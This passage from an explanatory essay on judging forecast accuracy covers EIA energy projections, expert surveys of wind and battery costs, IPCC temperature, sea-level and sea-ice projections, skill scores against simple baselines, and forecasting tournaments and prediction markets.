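| Solar generation | 46.2% | 20% |
| Coal generation | 48.8% | 98% |

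Total energy use is fairly easy to project because people keep cars, boilers and factories for many years. Prices are much harder to project. Projections of most quantities also erred in a clear direction, with too much coal and too little gas, wind and solar. These errors are connected because generation from all sources has to add up to demand, so projecting too much coal means projecting less of everything else.

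Part of the bias is deliberate. The Reference case assumes that current laws stay the same and that tax credits expire on schedule, but Congress repeatedly extended the credits for wind and solar. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) calls the outlook "not a set of predictions". Its projections are conditional, like most of the IPCC's. Besides changes in policy, EIA cites rapid falls in the cost of wind and solar and unexpected gains in shale gas productivity as causes of the errors.

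Even people who calculate absolute errors can misread them. At one point, the 2022 review describes gas generation projections as about 19.8% higher than the actual figures, but its tables show that 92% of the projections were too low. The writer seems to have read an unsigned average as a signed one.

Percentages also treat high and low errors differently, because a projection of a positive quantity can be any percentage too high but at most 100% too low. In 2007, EIA projected that in 2021 solar would generate 3.5 billion kilowatt-hours and coal 2,554 billion. The actual figures were 163.7 billion and 899 billion. The coal projection was 184% too high and the solar projection 98% too low, even though coal was wrong by a factor of about three and solar by a factor of 47. Someone planning power stations might still care more about the coal error, which was about ten times as large in kilowatt-hours.

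Percentage errors are meaningless for quantities close to zero. The average error for net petroleum imports was 488%, largely because actual net imports passed through zero as the United States went from net importer to net exporter.

### How errors grow with the horizon

The 2022 review also gives the standard deviation of the percentage errors at each horizon, which measures how much the errors varied across editions. Horizons are counted from the first year each edition projected.

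| Quantity | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity sales | 1.6% | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Total energy consumption | 2.3% | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| Crude oil production | 6.3% | 16.0% | 21.2% |
| Coal consumption | 5.3% | 21.4% | 41.3% |
| Solar generation | 12.3% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

Most rows look sensible, because the spread grows with the horizon. But solar appears to become easier to predict further ahead, because the standard deviation measures the scatter of errors around their own average and ignores how large that average is. The signed errors in EIA's tables average about +6% for solar at one year, −54% at five years and −88% at ten. Editions that looked ten years ahead were all wrong by nearly the same amount. At fourteen years, the two available projections were 97.4% and 97.2% too low, so the standard deviation was only 0.2%.

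EIA adapted this measure from a 2017 paper by Lynn Kaack and colleagues on using past errors to draw ranges around new projections. The method suits electricity sales, but it would have failed badly for solar without a correction for bias. The 2012 edition projected 24.1 billion kilowatt-hours of solar generation for 2021. A standard deviation of 6% implies a 90% range of about 21.7 to 26.5 billion. Actual generation was 163.7 billion, which would have given that range an interval score of nearly 2,750. A range of zero to 200 billion, too wide to be much use as a forecast, would have had a better score of 200.

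EIA's outlooks also include cases with higher or lower economic growth, oil prices, and oil and gas supply, which are something like ranges. EIA doesn't state probabilities for these cases, so nobody can calculate whether they contained the outcome as often as they should. In some years the range was too narrow, because actual gas production was above even the case that assumed unusually plentiful supply and fast technical progress.

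### Expert surveys of wind costs

Surveys that ask experts for probabilities avoid that problem. In 2015 a group led by Ryan Wiser of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory asked wind specialists what electricity from a typical new project would cost in future years. Each expert gave a middle estimate, a low estimate with a 10% chance that the cost would fall below it, and a high estimate with a 10% chance that the cost would exceed it. The low and high estimates form an 80% range.

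The group repeated the survey in 2020 with 140 experts and checked the forecasts from the first. In *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021) report that the cost of onshore wind power fell by 28% to 36% between 2014 and 2019, depending on the source. Offshore costs fell by 28% to 49%. Both falls were far larger than the median expert had expected, even in the low-cost case.

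Cheaper loans and materials explain only a little of the gap, perhaps 5% of the cost of onshore wind. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) suggests several other causes, including competitive auctions and the rapid growth of turbines. The experts had named turbine size as the most important way to cut costs, so they were right about the mechanism but expected turbines to grow more slowly. By 2019, turbines had achieved 44% to 48% of the growth the experts had forecast for 2014 to 2030, in less than a third of the time.

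This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it first seems, because an outcome should fall below the low estimate one time in ten. Onshore and offshore wind costs shared many causes, so the two misses count for less than two independent ones, and agreement among many experts doesn't add outcomes. The survey also looked as far ahead as 2050, and costs could still return to the experts' range.

Wiser and colleagues also found that the more accurate experts had given lower estimates and left a wider gap between their low and middle ones. Because costs fell further than almost anyone expected, any expert whose low estimate was very low was bound to score well, so the finding doesn't show that experts who admit more uncertainty forecast better. If costs had risen, the same experts might have come last.

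The 2020 experts expected much lower costs than the 2015 experts had. Their middle estimates for 2050 were 43% lower for onshore wind and 54% lower for offshore turbines fixed to the seabed. They predicted about the same percentage falls as in 2015, but from a lower starting point, and did not expect the recent faster pace to continue. Their onshore estimates imply that costs will drop by about 13% each time the world's wind capacity doubles, which is in line with the long-term record of 10% to 20%. Between 2014 and 2019, costs dropped by 35% to 46% per doubling.

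### Experts compared with models

A wider comparison points in the same direction. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested expert surveys against simple models that extend past cost trends. Some models assume that costs fall by a steady percentage each year, and others that they fall by a steady percentage each time total production doubles. The researchers started the models in various past years, using the data up to then, and compared the forecasts for 2019 with actual costs. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the six technologies as nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which use electricity to make hydrogen.

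The models' 90% ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' middle estimates were also closer than the experts' for five of the six technologies, as Jing Meng explains in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. But both groups' middle estimates were too high for five of the six.

The models' ranges may have had better coverage only because they were wider. In a separate set of forecasts for 2030, Meng and colleagues found that experts generally gave narrower ranges than models. An interval score would show whether the better coverage made up for the extra width. The models' middle estimates were also closer, which suggests that width wasn't their only advantage, though six related technologies over at most ten years are a small sample. For onshore wind, Wiser and colleagues calculated that extending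 the historical trend would have been about as inaccurate as the median expert.

Batteries are a more extreme case. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* describes a database of about 1,100 expert forecasts relating to electric trucks. The forecasts varied widely, but their best-fit line put battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Packs reached that price in 2024, 26 years earlier, though a reader in the early 2020s might have thought the price forecast only somewhat cautious.

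Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries are famous because their costs fell so quickly, so choosing them as test cases biases the result towards finding experts too pessimistic. Experts are not always too pessimistic, since many of the energy and transport technologies in Japan's old surveys never arrived. The safer lesson is that when a technology is growing by multiples, a range of plus or minus 10% or 20% is almost certainly too narrow, and experts should give their ranges as factors instead. A factor of ten either way around EIA's 2012 solar projection gives 2.4 to 241 billion kilowatt-hours, which is embarrassingly wide but includes the actual figure.

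*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Sievert and colleagues, 2024) describes a different approach, in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising. The researchers then use the past record of similar technologies to convert those ratings into a range of likely cost reductions. When they tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped actual costs by 83% to 100%. However, the researchers already knew how those three technologies had turned out, and a measure of overlap, like coverage, doesn't penalise very wide ranges.

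## Grading projections that depend on assumptions, as in IPCC reports

Most IPCC projections are conditional, so a grader can't grade them like weather forecasts. If people burn less coal than the authors assumed, the world will warm less than projected even if the authors understood the climate perfectly.

### Why a projection can miss

The emissions assumed in a projection may be wrong. They depend on population, economic growth, technology and politics, which climate scientists have no special ability to predict. The climate may also respond more or less strongly than the scientists expected. Finally, temperatures vary naturally. El Niño years, when warm water spreads across the tropical Pacific, are warmer worldwide, and La Niña years are cooler. Projections of the long-term trend don't include the timing of these events, so a comparison that starts in a cool year and ends in a warm one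 will exaggerate the underlying warming.

McKitrick (2020), a critic of climate models, describes the steps from emissions to warming. The emissions come from social and economic projections made outside the climate model. A submodel calculates how much of each gas will be in the air and converts this into radiative forcing, the extra energy trapped, in watts per square metre (W/m²). The rest of the climate model calculates how much warming the forcing causes.

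Errors in forcing can therefore come from mistakes about nature as well as mistakes about human behaviour. For example, scientists who overestimate how much carbon dioxide stays in the air will project too much forcing even from correct emissions. A grader who excuses every error in forcing will excuse both kinds of mistake.

### Warming per unit of forcing

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, separated errors in forcing from errors in the climate's response. For each old projection, and for the real world over the same years, they calculated:

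implied response = (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing) × 3.7 W/m²

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air produces a forcing of about 3.7 W/m², so the implied response is roughly the warming to expect by the time a gradual rise has doubled it. Here is an invented projection with two possible outcomes:

| | Warming per decade | Rise in forcing per decade | Implied response |
|---|---|---|---|
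| Projection | 0.3°C | 0.6 W/m² | 1.85°C |
| Outcome A | 0.2°C | 0.4 W/m² | 1.85°C |
| Outcome B | 0.2°C | 0.5 W/m² | 1.48°C |

The projection ran 50% too warm in both cases. In outcome A, the whole error came from the forcing, and the scientists were right about how strongly the climate responds. In outcome B, the same model with the correct forcing would have projected 0.25°C per decade. Half of the error therefore came from the forcing and half from the response or natural variability, but this calculation can't separate those last two.

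Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its error with the error from predicting no change. A perfect projection scores 1, and one no better than predicting no change scores 0. The invented projection was off by 0.1°C per decade, and predicting no change would have been off by 0.2°C, so the projection's skill on temperature is 0.5. Its skill on the implied response is 1 in outcome A and 0.75 in outcome B.

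The method assumes that warming is proportional to forcing, which holds only if forcing changes fairly steadily. Oceans warm slowly, so temperatures lag behind a sudden jump in forcing and keep rising for a while after forcing levels off. The researchers left out volcanic eruptions for this reason. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen published three scenarios, and in the lowest, Scenario C, forcing stayed roughly constant after 2000. Its skill was 0.66 on temperature but only 0.28 on the implied response. The low score is weak evidence about the quality of Hansen's model, which scored about 0.8 on the implied response in the other two scenarios.

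Adjusting for forcing can also show that a projection was accurate by luck. One from 1970 had a skill of 0.91 on temperature but 0.41 on the implied response to forcing. Like several others from that decade, it probably exaggerated the response because it left out the time the oceans take to absorb heat. Its only greenhouse gas was carbon dioxide, so its forcing was too low, and the two errors largely cancelled out.

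The "actual" forcing is also an estimate, so Hausfather and colleagues used 1,000 versions of it to reflect the uncertainty. The temperature comparison is also imperfect, because the models give air temperature everywhere while the observations use water temperature at sea. This probably makes the models look about 7% too warm.

### The record on temperature

The table gives the skill scores for the first four IPCC reports, with 95% ranges in brackets.

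| Report | Years graded | Skill on implied response | Skill on temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1990–2017 | 0.86 (0.68 to 0.99) | 0.63 (0.29 to 0.87) |
| 1995 | 1995–2017 | 0.66 (0.49 to 0.91) | 0.73 (0.58 to 0.95) |
| 2001 | 2001–2017 | 0.76 (−0.13 to 0.98) | 0.81 (0.15 to 0.98) |
| 2007 | 2007–2017 | 0.60 (0.37 to 0.93) | 0.56 (0.35 to 0.92) |

Forcing in the 1990 projection rose 55% faster than it did in reality. The projection was too warm, so its skill score of 0.63 means that it had roughly 37% too much warming. Dividing 1.37 by 1.55 gives 0.88, so the model behind this projection, which critics cite as alarmist, seems to have produced about 12% too little warming for each unit of forcing. That difference is well within the uncertainty, but adjusting for forcing changes the result from a 37% overestimate to, if anything, a slight underestimate.

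Dave Frame and Dáithí Stone (2013) had already checked the 1990 projection at its halfway point and found observed warming at or just above the bottom of the predicted range. Frame considered the predictions "reasonably accurate", according to Victoria University's *Victoria climate change*, and Skeptical Science's *Add Frame and Stone to the List of Papers* treats the result as confirmation. That is generous for a result at the edge of the range. A better summary is that the projection was too warm and that most of the excess came from the assumed forcing.

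Of 17 projections published from 1970 to 2001, ten were consistent with observed temperatures, and 14 were consistent with the observed response of temperature to forcing. Some of that increase may come from wider error bars, because Hausfather and colleagues called a projection consistent if the 95% range for its difference from observations included zero, and uncertainty about forcing widens that range. Average skill was 0.69 on both measures. Adjusting for forcing raised the scores of projections that had used inaccurate forcing, such as the 1990 report's, and lowered the scores of some that had been right by luck.

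Later reports relied on large collections of models from research groups around the world. These models projected slightly too little warming over land. Under a moderate emissions scenario, their average warming from the start of the projections to 2020 was 0.20°C below observations for the 2007 report, 0.07°C below for the 2013 report and 0.17°C below for the 2021 report, though the last figure covers only six years.

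A grader should count only the years after a projection was made and report the fit to earlier years separately, because matching the past is easier when modellers can adjust their models until they fit it. In *Comparing climate models with observations* (The Climate Brink, December 2025), Hausfather reports that since 1970 the 2007 IPCC report's models have matched the observed warming almost exactly, while the 2013 report's models have warmed about 10% too fast and the 2021 report's about 23% too fast. Most of those years had already passed when modelling groups ran the models. The newest models used measured greenhouse gases up to 2015, so only the last decade tests them as projections.

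### How the date of grading changes the result

Between 1998 and 2012 the world seemed to warm unusually slowly, and models looked too warm. Part of the apparent slowdown came from the switch from ships to buoys for measuring sea temperatures, and part came from natural variability. Over the 15 years to 2025 the world warmed by about 0.4°C per decade, and the models for the 2013 report now look too cool. According to The Climate Brink, the gap between those models and observations is now larger than it was in 2012, and in the opposite direction.

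The recent rate is probably higher than the underlying trend, because 2011 had a strong La Niña and 2024 a fairly strong El Niño. Hausfather and other researchers estimate that human activity is warming the world by about 0.27°C per decade. If that is right, about a third of the recent rate is temporary.

Hansen's middle scenario from 1988 also looks more accurate when graded later. Up to 2017 it had overestimated warming by about 54%. According to RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, updated in January 2026, it projected 0.29°C per decade from 1984 and the world warmed by 0.23°C per decade, an overestimate of about 26%. The projection was the same in both comparisons, but they start in different years, so they aren't exactly equivalent.

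One remedy is to average over long periods. In 1999 scientists at Britain's Met Office and the University of Oxford forecast that the decade to December 2012 would be a quarter of a degree warmer than the decade to August 1996. Carbon Brief's *What does it mean when a climate model gets it right?* reports that they were right to within a few hundredths of a degree. Another remedy, used by The Climate Brink, is to calculate the trend from every possible starting year and show them all. That stops a grader from choosing a flattering starting year, although every trend still ends in the same recent, unusually warm years.

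### Were the assumed emissions realistic?

*An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions* (Pedersen, Santos and colleagues, 2021) compared four generations of IPCC scenarios with actual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry. From 1990 to 2018, actual emissions stayed close to the medium scenarios in each set. The scenarios did not consistently overestimate or underestimate global emissions.

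This is consistent with the 1990 report's 55% error in forcing, because other gases also trap heat and the report's headline path was only one of several scenarios. For Hansen's middle scenario, much of the error in forcing came from methane and halocarbons, a group of industrial gases, so a grader who checked only carbon dioxide would have missed it.

Errors also offset each other in the global total. Emissions in richer countries were close to scenarios that emphasized sustainability, and those in the rest of the world were close to scenarios of rapid growth. The scenarios were less accurate about renewable and nuclear energy. Here too, the result depended on when the scenarios were checked. Emissions grew quickly between 1999 and 2012, then more slowly. In 2007, some researchers argued that emissions were rising faster than in most of the scenarios with heavy use of fossil fuels.

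Like EIA's alternative cases, the scenarios came without probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Pedersen and colleagues stress that scenarios "are not predictions". Such scenarios are a reasonable way to explore possible futures, but a government planning sea walls needs to know whether a high-emissions path has a 5% or a 50% chance. Pielke (2022) criticises the IPCC for not evaluating how plausible its central scenarios are. Without that evaluation, the panel's conditional projections can all be correct and still mislead readers about what will probably happen.

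### Sea level and ice

Sea level is harder to project than temperature because it depends on several processes, including the expansion of warming water and the melting of glaciers and ice sheets. Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues (2025) checked the sea-level projection in the IPCC's second report, dated 1995 and published in 1996. According to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, the report's best estimate was a rise of almost 8 cm over thirty years, and the actual rise was about 9 cm.

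The projected total sea level rise was only about 1 cm too low because its errors partly cancelled out. The projection included very little from ice sheets and underestimated their contribution by more than 2 cm, so it must have overestimated the other contributions by roughly 1 cm. In the 1990s, scientists knew little about how warm ocean water could melt the Antarctic ice sheet from below, and Greenland's ice has also flowed into the sea faster than they foresaw. According to the Antarctic Environments Portal, they put Antarctica's contribution to sea level rise close to zero until the early 2000s.

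Only the total rise in sea level matters to a town deciding how high to build a wall by 2025. The ice sheets matter more in projections to 2100, because their contribution could grow a great deal and other errors may not offset a mistake in estimating it next time. A grader should therefore score the components as well as the total.

The size of the error also depends on the measurement used. *The rate of global sea level rise doubled* gives a rise of 11.1 cm from 1993 to the end of 2023. Against that figure, a projection of 8 cm is 28% too low instead of about 11%. The same source estimates that the yearly rise increased from about 2.1 mm in 1993 to 4.5 mm in 2023, so the result also depends on which thirty years are used.

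Sea level rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006, more than 50% above the projection in the IPCC's 2001 report, according to Scientific American. In *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, Camargo found that the 2013 report's projections agreed with observations within a 90% range across 96% of the ocean area studied. The average projected rise from 2007 to 2022 was 4.0 mm a year and the observed rise was 3.7 mm.

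The 96% is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem. It counts places where the range around the projection overlapped the range around the observations, which is an easier test than whether the observation fell inside the projected range. Neighbouring patches of ocean also rise and fall together, so they are not independent tests. The researchers tried three ways of removing natural variability from the observations and judged them partly by how closely the results matched the projections. A grader should choose the method without looking at the projections.

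Projections of Arctic sea ice were among the clearest failures. Gavin Schmidt's *Predicted Arctic sea ice trends over time* (2025) compares models with the observed area of ocean covered by ice each September, when it is smallest. The models for the 2007 report showed an average loss of 4.5% per decade from 1979 to 2024, but the actual loss was 11%. Only five of their 46 simulations showed a loss of more than 10%. Models for the 2013 report averaged 8%. The newest models average 11% on a slightly different measure, by which the actual loss was 13%.

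Schmidt attributes the better match to many small improvements, such as better ice physics and finer detail. But modellers knew about the earlier failure while building the newer models, and most of the years compared had already happened. The better match is encouraging, but it is not yet a successful forecast.

Since then, the ice has stopped shrinking quickly. England, Polvani and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Arctic Sea Ice Loss in the Last 20 Years*, found no statistically significant decline in September ice between 2005 and 2024. The loss over those years was four to five times slower than between 1993 and 2012. In recent models, the chance of such a pause averages nearly 20%, ranging from zero to about 40% in individual models. Several studies suggest that natural variability contributed at least as much as human influence to the steep loss of the 2000s. If so, the older models still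 projected too slow a decline, but their error was smaller than it seemed in 2012. A few scientists had extrapolated the steep decline and wrongly predicted an ice-free summer before 2020.

Opinion about Antarctic sea ice has changed too. Roach and Polvani (2026) report that a rapid decline over the past decade changed how observations compare with models, and that one group of researchers concluded that observed trends are now consistent with the models again.

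### Is the IPCC too cautious or too alarming?

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue that climate scientists tend towards less alarming estimates. They call this "erring on the side of least drama" and suggest that scientific norms such as restraint, scepticism and moderation contribute to it. A scientist may fear that predicting a catastrophe, unlike predicting modest change, will look emotional or unprofessional. Their examples include the Arctic ozone layer and the West Antarctic ice sheet. They acknowledge that assessments have sometimes predicted too much change, but say this is less common.

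James McCarthy of Harvard made a similar claim in 2010. In Scientific American's *Despite Climategate, IPCC Mostly Underestimates Climate Change*, he imagines one ledger of the IPCC's overestimates and another of its underestimates, and says the second would be much longer. He wrongly includes the 1990 temperature projection, which was too warm, among the conservative ones.

The ice record is much better evidence that the reports were too cautious. Scientists underestimated ice loss from Greenland and Antarctica, and the models for the 2007 report badly underestimated the loss of Arctic sea ice. Sea level projections from 1995 and 2001 were also too low, though the 2013 report's projection was slightly too high. The ice sheet and sea level errors are not fully independent evidence, because underestimating ice sheet loss also lowers the sea level projection.

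Scientists who consistently underestimate a change may have been afraid of sounding dramatic, or they may not have known about a process, as seems to have happened with warm water under the Antarctic ice. To distinguish the two, a panel could ask each author for a private estimate before the group begins drafting. If the published figures were regularly less alarming than the private ones, restraint would be a good explanation. If they matched, the authors were probably mistaken.

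People who think climate science exaggerates usually point to models. In *Tropical Tropospheric Temperature Trends, 1979-2025*, Roy Spencer, a longstanding critic, compared 39 climate models with temperatures several kilometres up in the tropical atmosphere. Every model simulated faster warming than weather balloons, satellites and combined weather records indicate.

RealClimate (2026) disputes the method behind these comparisons. Even if the gap is as large as reported, the models share methods and are all compared with the one history of the real tropics, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than 39 independent misses would be.

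The complaint is also about models, whose projections can differ from the panel's own. Some of the newest models project far more warming than earlier ones when carbon dioxide doubles. The 2021 report acknowledged this and didn't use the plain average of the models for its main projections of future warming. Its own projections were closer to those of the previous generation of models. Anyone grading the IPCC should grade what the panel published, and could give it credit for correcting a bias in its sources.

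Surface temperatures give little support to either the charge that IPCC projections are too high or the charge that they are too low. The 1990 projection was too warm, mainly because its forcing was too high, while recent warming has been at or above the top of the range in some later models. Hausfather and colleagues found no sign that the models they examined consistently overestimated or underestimated warming. The evidence that the IPCC has been too cautious is strongest for ice, but it would be a mistake to raise every IPCC projection because those for ice loss were too low.

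Grading every numerical projection in each report would be fairer than relying on McCarthy's ledgers, because people remember a collapsing ice shelf better than a rainfall trend that turned out as expected.

### What "if" clauses in AI reports would need

The climate method works because emissions, the condition, are separate from the warming they cause, and scientists can measure both. In the UN panel's sentence about AI agents, the condition and the outcome were not separate, because both concerned the length of the tasks that agents can finish.

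Suppose a panel instead writes that if the computing power used to train the largest AI systems quadruples each year, the length of the tasks agents can finish will double every six months. Quadrupling is two doublings, so the panel expects one doubling of task length for each doubling of computing power. There are several ways this could turn out:

| Computing power each year | Task length each year | Doublings of task length per doubling of computing power |
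|---|---|---|
| Quadruples (the projection) | Quadruples | 1 |
| Doubles | Doubles | 1 |
| Quadruples | Doubles | 0.5 |

Suppose a panel projects that task length will quadruple if computing power quadruples. If both only double, the panel expected too much progress but was right about the relationship between them. If computing power quadruples but task length only doubles, the condition was met and the panel was wrong about the relationship.

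To make this possible, the panel would have to name the data it will use for computing power and the test it will use for task length. It should also give a range for the relationship between the two and a separate probability that computing power will grow as assumed. Without that probability, the panel could blame any miss on the condition. It should also publish its calculation so that a later grader can rerun it with the actual figures. Hausfather and colleagues had to read some old forcing figures off published graphs.

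The relationship between computing power and the length of tasks that agents can finish is likely to be less stable than the one between forcing and warming. Better training methods can let agents finish longer tasks without extra computing power, so the panel would need to state an assumption about those methods too. But if researchers judge a training method by how much better the resulting AI performs, they are using the outcome to measure the cause, and almost no result could show the projection was wrong.

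The panel should also say how far reality can depart from the assumption before the adjustment stops being meaningful. In most of the climate projections that Hausfather and colleagues graded, forcing rose no more than 1.3 times as fast as the best estimate of actual forcing. If computing power stopped growing, a projection based on rapid growth would give little indication of what to expect. Hansen's Scenario C had the reverse problem, because it assumed that forcing would stop growing.

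Some conditions can't be adjusted. For example, "if governments introduce no new safety rules" is either true or false, and there is no obvious way to convert a projection that assumes no new rules into one that assumes some. The panel would have to define what counts as a new rule and give a separate forecast for each case, as in the blackout example.

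## Comparing a panel with simpler ways of forecasting

The Canadian analysts and the writers of the American reports answered different questions, so their Brier scores of 0.074 and 0.252 aren't directly comparable. A skill score compares each panel with a baseline on the same questions, and gives the share of the baseline's error that the panel removes:

skill = 1 − (panel's score ÷ baseline's score)

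The invented panel that scored 0.135 has a skill of 1 − 0.135 ÷ 0.25 = 0.46 against a baseline of always forecasting 50%. A panel that does worse than the baseline has negative skill.

A forecaster's skill score depends on which baseline the grader chooses. According to *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record*, the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus scored 0.207 on a set of yes-or-no questions about AI, which is a skill of 0.17 against always saying 50%. If only 20% of the events had happened, always saying 20% would have scored 0.16, and the crowd's 0.207 would be a skill of −0.29 against that baseline. The forecasting company Hypermind reports that its markets had a skill of 45.6% against chance over 1,141 questions (Servan-Schreiber, 2026, *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*). That shows the markets contained information, but not that they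 contained more than a simpler method would have.

Graders should add up the penalties across questions before dividing the panel's by the baseline's. Suppose a baseline's penalties on two questions are 0.01 and 0.25, and the panel's are 0.04 and 0.09. The panel's skill is −3 on the first question and 0.64 on the second, which averages to −1.18. But its total penalty is half the baseline's, so its skill over both questions is 0.5. The average is misleading because an easy question, where the baseline's penalty is small, can outweigh all the others.

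### No change and trend extrapolation

The simplest baseline is "no change", which predicts that a quantity will stay at its latest value, or that the present situation will continue. For an event such as a coup, this means a forecast of 0%, which would get an infinite penalty under logarithmic scoring if the coup happened. The grader can use the past frequency instead, which is 5% a year for a country with three coups in 60 years.

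Trend extrapolation predicts that a quantity will keep changing as it has in the past, but there is more than one way to extend a trend. Suppose a technology's output was 100 units in 2015, 120 in 2016 and 144 in 2017. A panel then forecasts 350 units for 2027. The actual figure is 600, so the panel's error is 250.

| Baseline | Forecast for 2027 | Error | Panel's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 144 | 456 | 0.45 |
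| Adds 24 units a year, as in 2017 | 384 | 216 | −0.16 |
| Grows 20% a year | 892 | 292 | 0.14 |

The panel beats two of these baselines and loses to the third, so the grader should choose a baseline in advance or report all three. The grader should also use the data that was available when the panel wrote its report, because statistical agencies often revise their figures later.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

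In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accurate short-term forecasters had distinctive views about human extinction. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. These covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The institute published the grades in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

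Experts answering questions in their own field were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, with accuracy that would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

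Individual experts and superforecasters did not beat either of two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Expertise should matter most when a trend breaks, which may happen in few of a set of 38 questions.

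The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, a gain that would move a typical forecaster ahead of roughly 84 people in 100. There is weak evidence that the medians beat a forecast of "no change", but they did not beat trend extrapolation. Taking the median helps because some people guess too high and others too low. It can't correct an error that nearly everyone shares, and there were two such errors in the tournament.

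One was about AI. The table shows the average probability that each group gave to what actually happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
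| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Forecasters made the opposite error on climate technology, expecting it to advance much faster than it did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high and the experts' was 60 times too high.

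In all six of these cases, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. The choice of topic therefore determines whether the results suggest that governments should listen to experts or to superforecasters. Faster progress in language models would raise the scores on all four AI questions, so those questions are closer to one independent piece of evidence than to four.

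Short-term accuracy did not show whose views about the long term to trust, although the organisers had hoped it would. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A real link could still exist, because 38 questions measure each person's ability imprecisely, which pulls any correlation towards zero. But for now, a person's record on these questions is little help in deciding whether to believe their estimate of the risk from AI. The next large group of questions comes due in 2030.

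### Intelligence reports against a prediction market

A prediction market lets people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens. If a share that pays a dollar costs 70 cents, the price implies about a 70% chance of the event. US intelligence agencies had an internal prediction market, where thousands of participants traded points instead of money. Stastny and Lehner took the 99 questions they had drawn from the multi-agency reports and posted them on this market. They then compared each probability that a reader had inferred from the reports with the market price on the day that reader answered.

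The market's average absolute error was 0.302, compared with 0.416 for the reports, and the market was closer on 69 of the 99 questions. It was also better calibrated, though not well calibrated. Only four of the 15 events with market probabilities between 60% and 80% happened.

The market had one advantage in this comparison. Its questions were posted between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out, so traders could use news that the reports' writers didn't have. Stastny and Lehner argue that this doesn't explain the market's lead. If it did, the lead should have grown with the delay, but it shrank from 0.170 for delays of 35 days or less to 0.017 for delays of more than 50. This is weak evidence, since the questions with long delays may have differed in other ways. A more direct check was to ask the readers what each report implied in light of recent events. Their error fell only to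 0.394, still well above the market's.

Mandel, in his published commentary, disputes both the result and the explanation that crowds are wise. Before reading the reports, the five readers had made their own forecasts, working alone, with a Brier score of 0.194, almost the same as the market's 0.188. After they read the reports, their score improved to 0.150. Mandel also points out that traders chose which questions to answer and when, while analysts usually have to answer what a policymaker asks. The traders were also volunteers, who may have been unusually good at forecasting, or at least unusually interested in it.

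Mandel also objects that the readers' own opinions leaked into their interpretations of the reports, but it isn't clear that this lowered the reports' scores. The readers' opinions were more accurate than their interpretations, so some leakage should have made the reports look better. Mandel answers that trying to suppress an opinion adds random error, which would make the reports look worse. The market was probably more accurate than what a reader could learn from the reports' forecasts, but the study doesn't show that trading was the reason.

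Both methods look poor against the much simpler one of giving the same probability for every question. Stastny and Lehner's calibration figures imply that only 18 of the 99 events happened. Someone who always answered 0% would have had a Brier score of 0.18, slightly better than that of the market, which had hundreds of regular traders. Any other fixed answer up to about 37% would also have beaten the market, and 10% would have scored about 0.16. The comparison is rough because Mandel's averages give more weight to questions with more readers. The reports are also classified, so nobody outside the agencies can check whether "no" always meant "no change".

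The reports may have been more useful than their forecasts. In 37 cases, a reader moved their own probability away from the report's forecast, and 32 of those changes made the reader more accurate. Stastny and Lehner think readers learned from the analysis of causes even when they rejected the conclusion. These cases are a small part of the data, but they are a reason not to scrap a panel merely because a market outscores it.

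Mandel suggests a cleaner experiment in which analysts working in the usual way and traders on the market answer the same questions. The analysts could give numbers or use the official probability words, which researchers would convert to numbers by taking the midpoint of each word's range. Adding a fixed baseline would take almost no extra work.

### A million crowd forecasts

Much more evidence exists about public crowds. In October 2026 the journal PNAS published a study by Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University and four colleagues. According to the Israeli science site Hayadan (2026), they analysed 1,014,122 forecasts in twelve subject areas over ten years. The forecasts came from the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold, and from Metaculus, where people state probabilities instead of trading.

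Overall, the crowds were very well calibrated, even after only the first quarter of a question's life, according to the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il (2026). Their accuracy improved as the deadline approached, mainly because they got better at distinguishing what would happen from what wouldn't.

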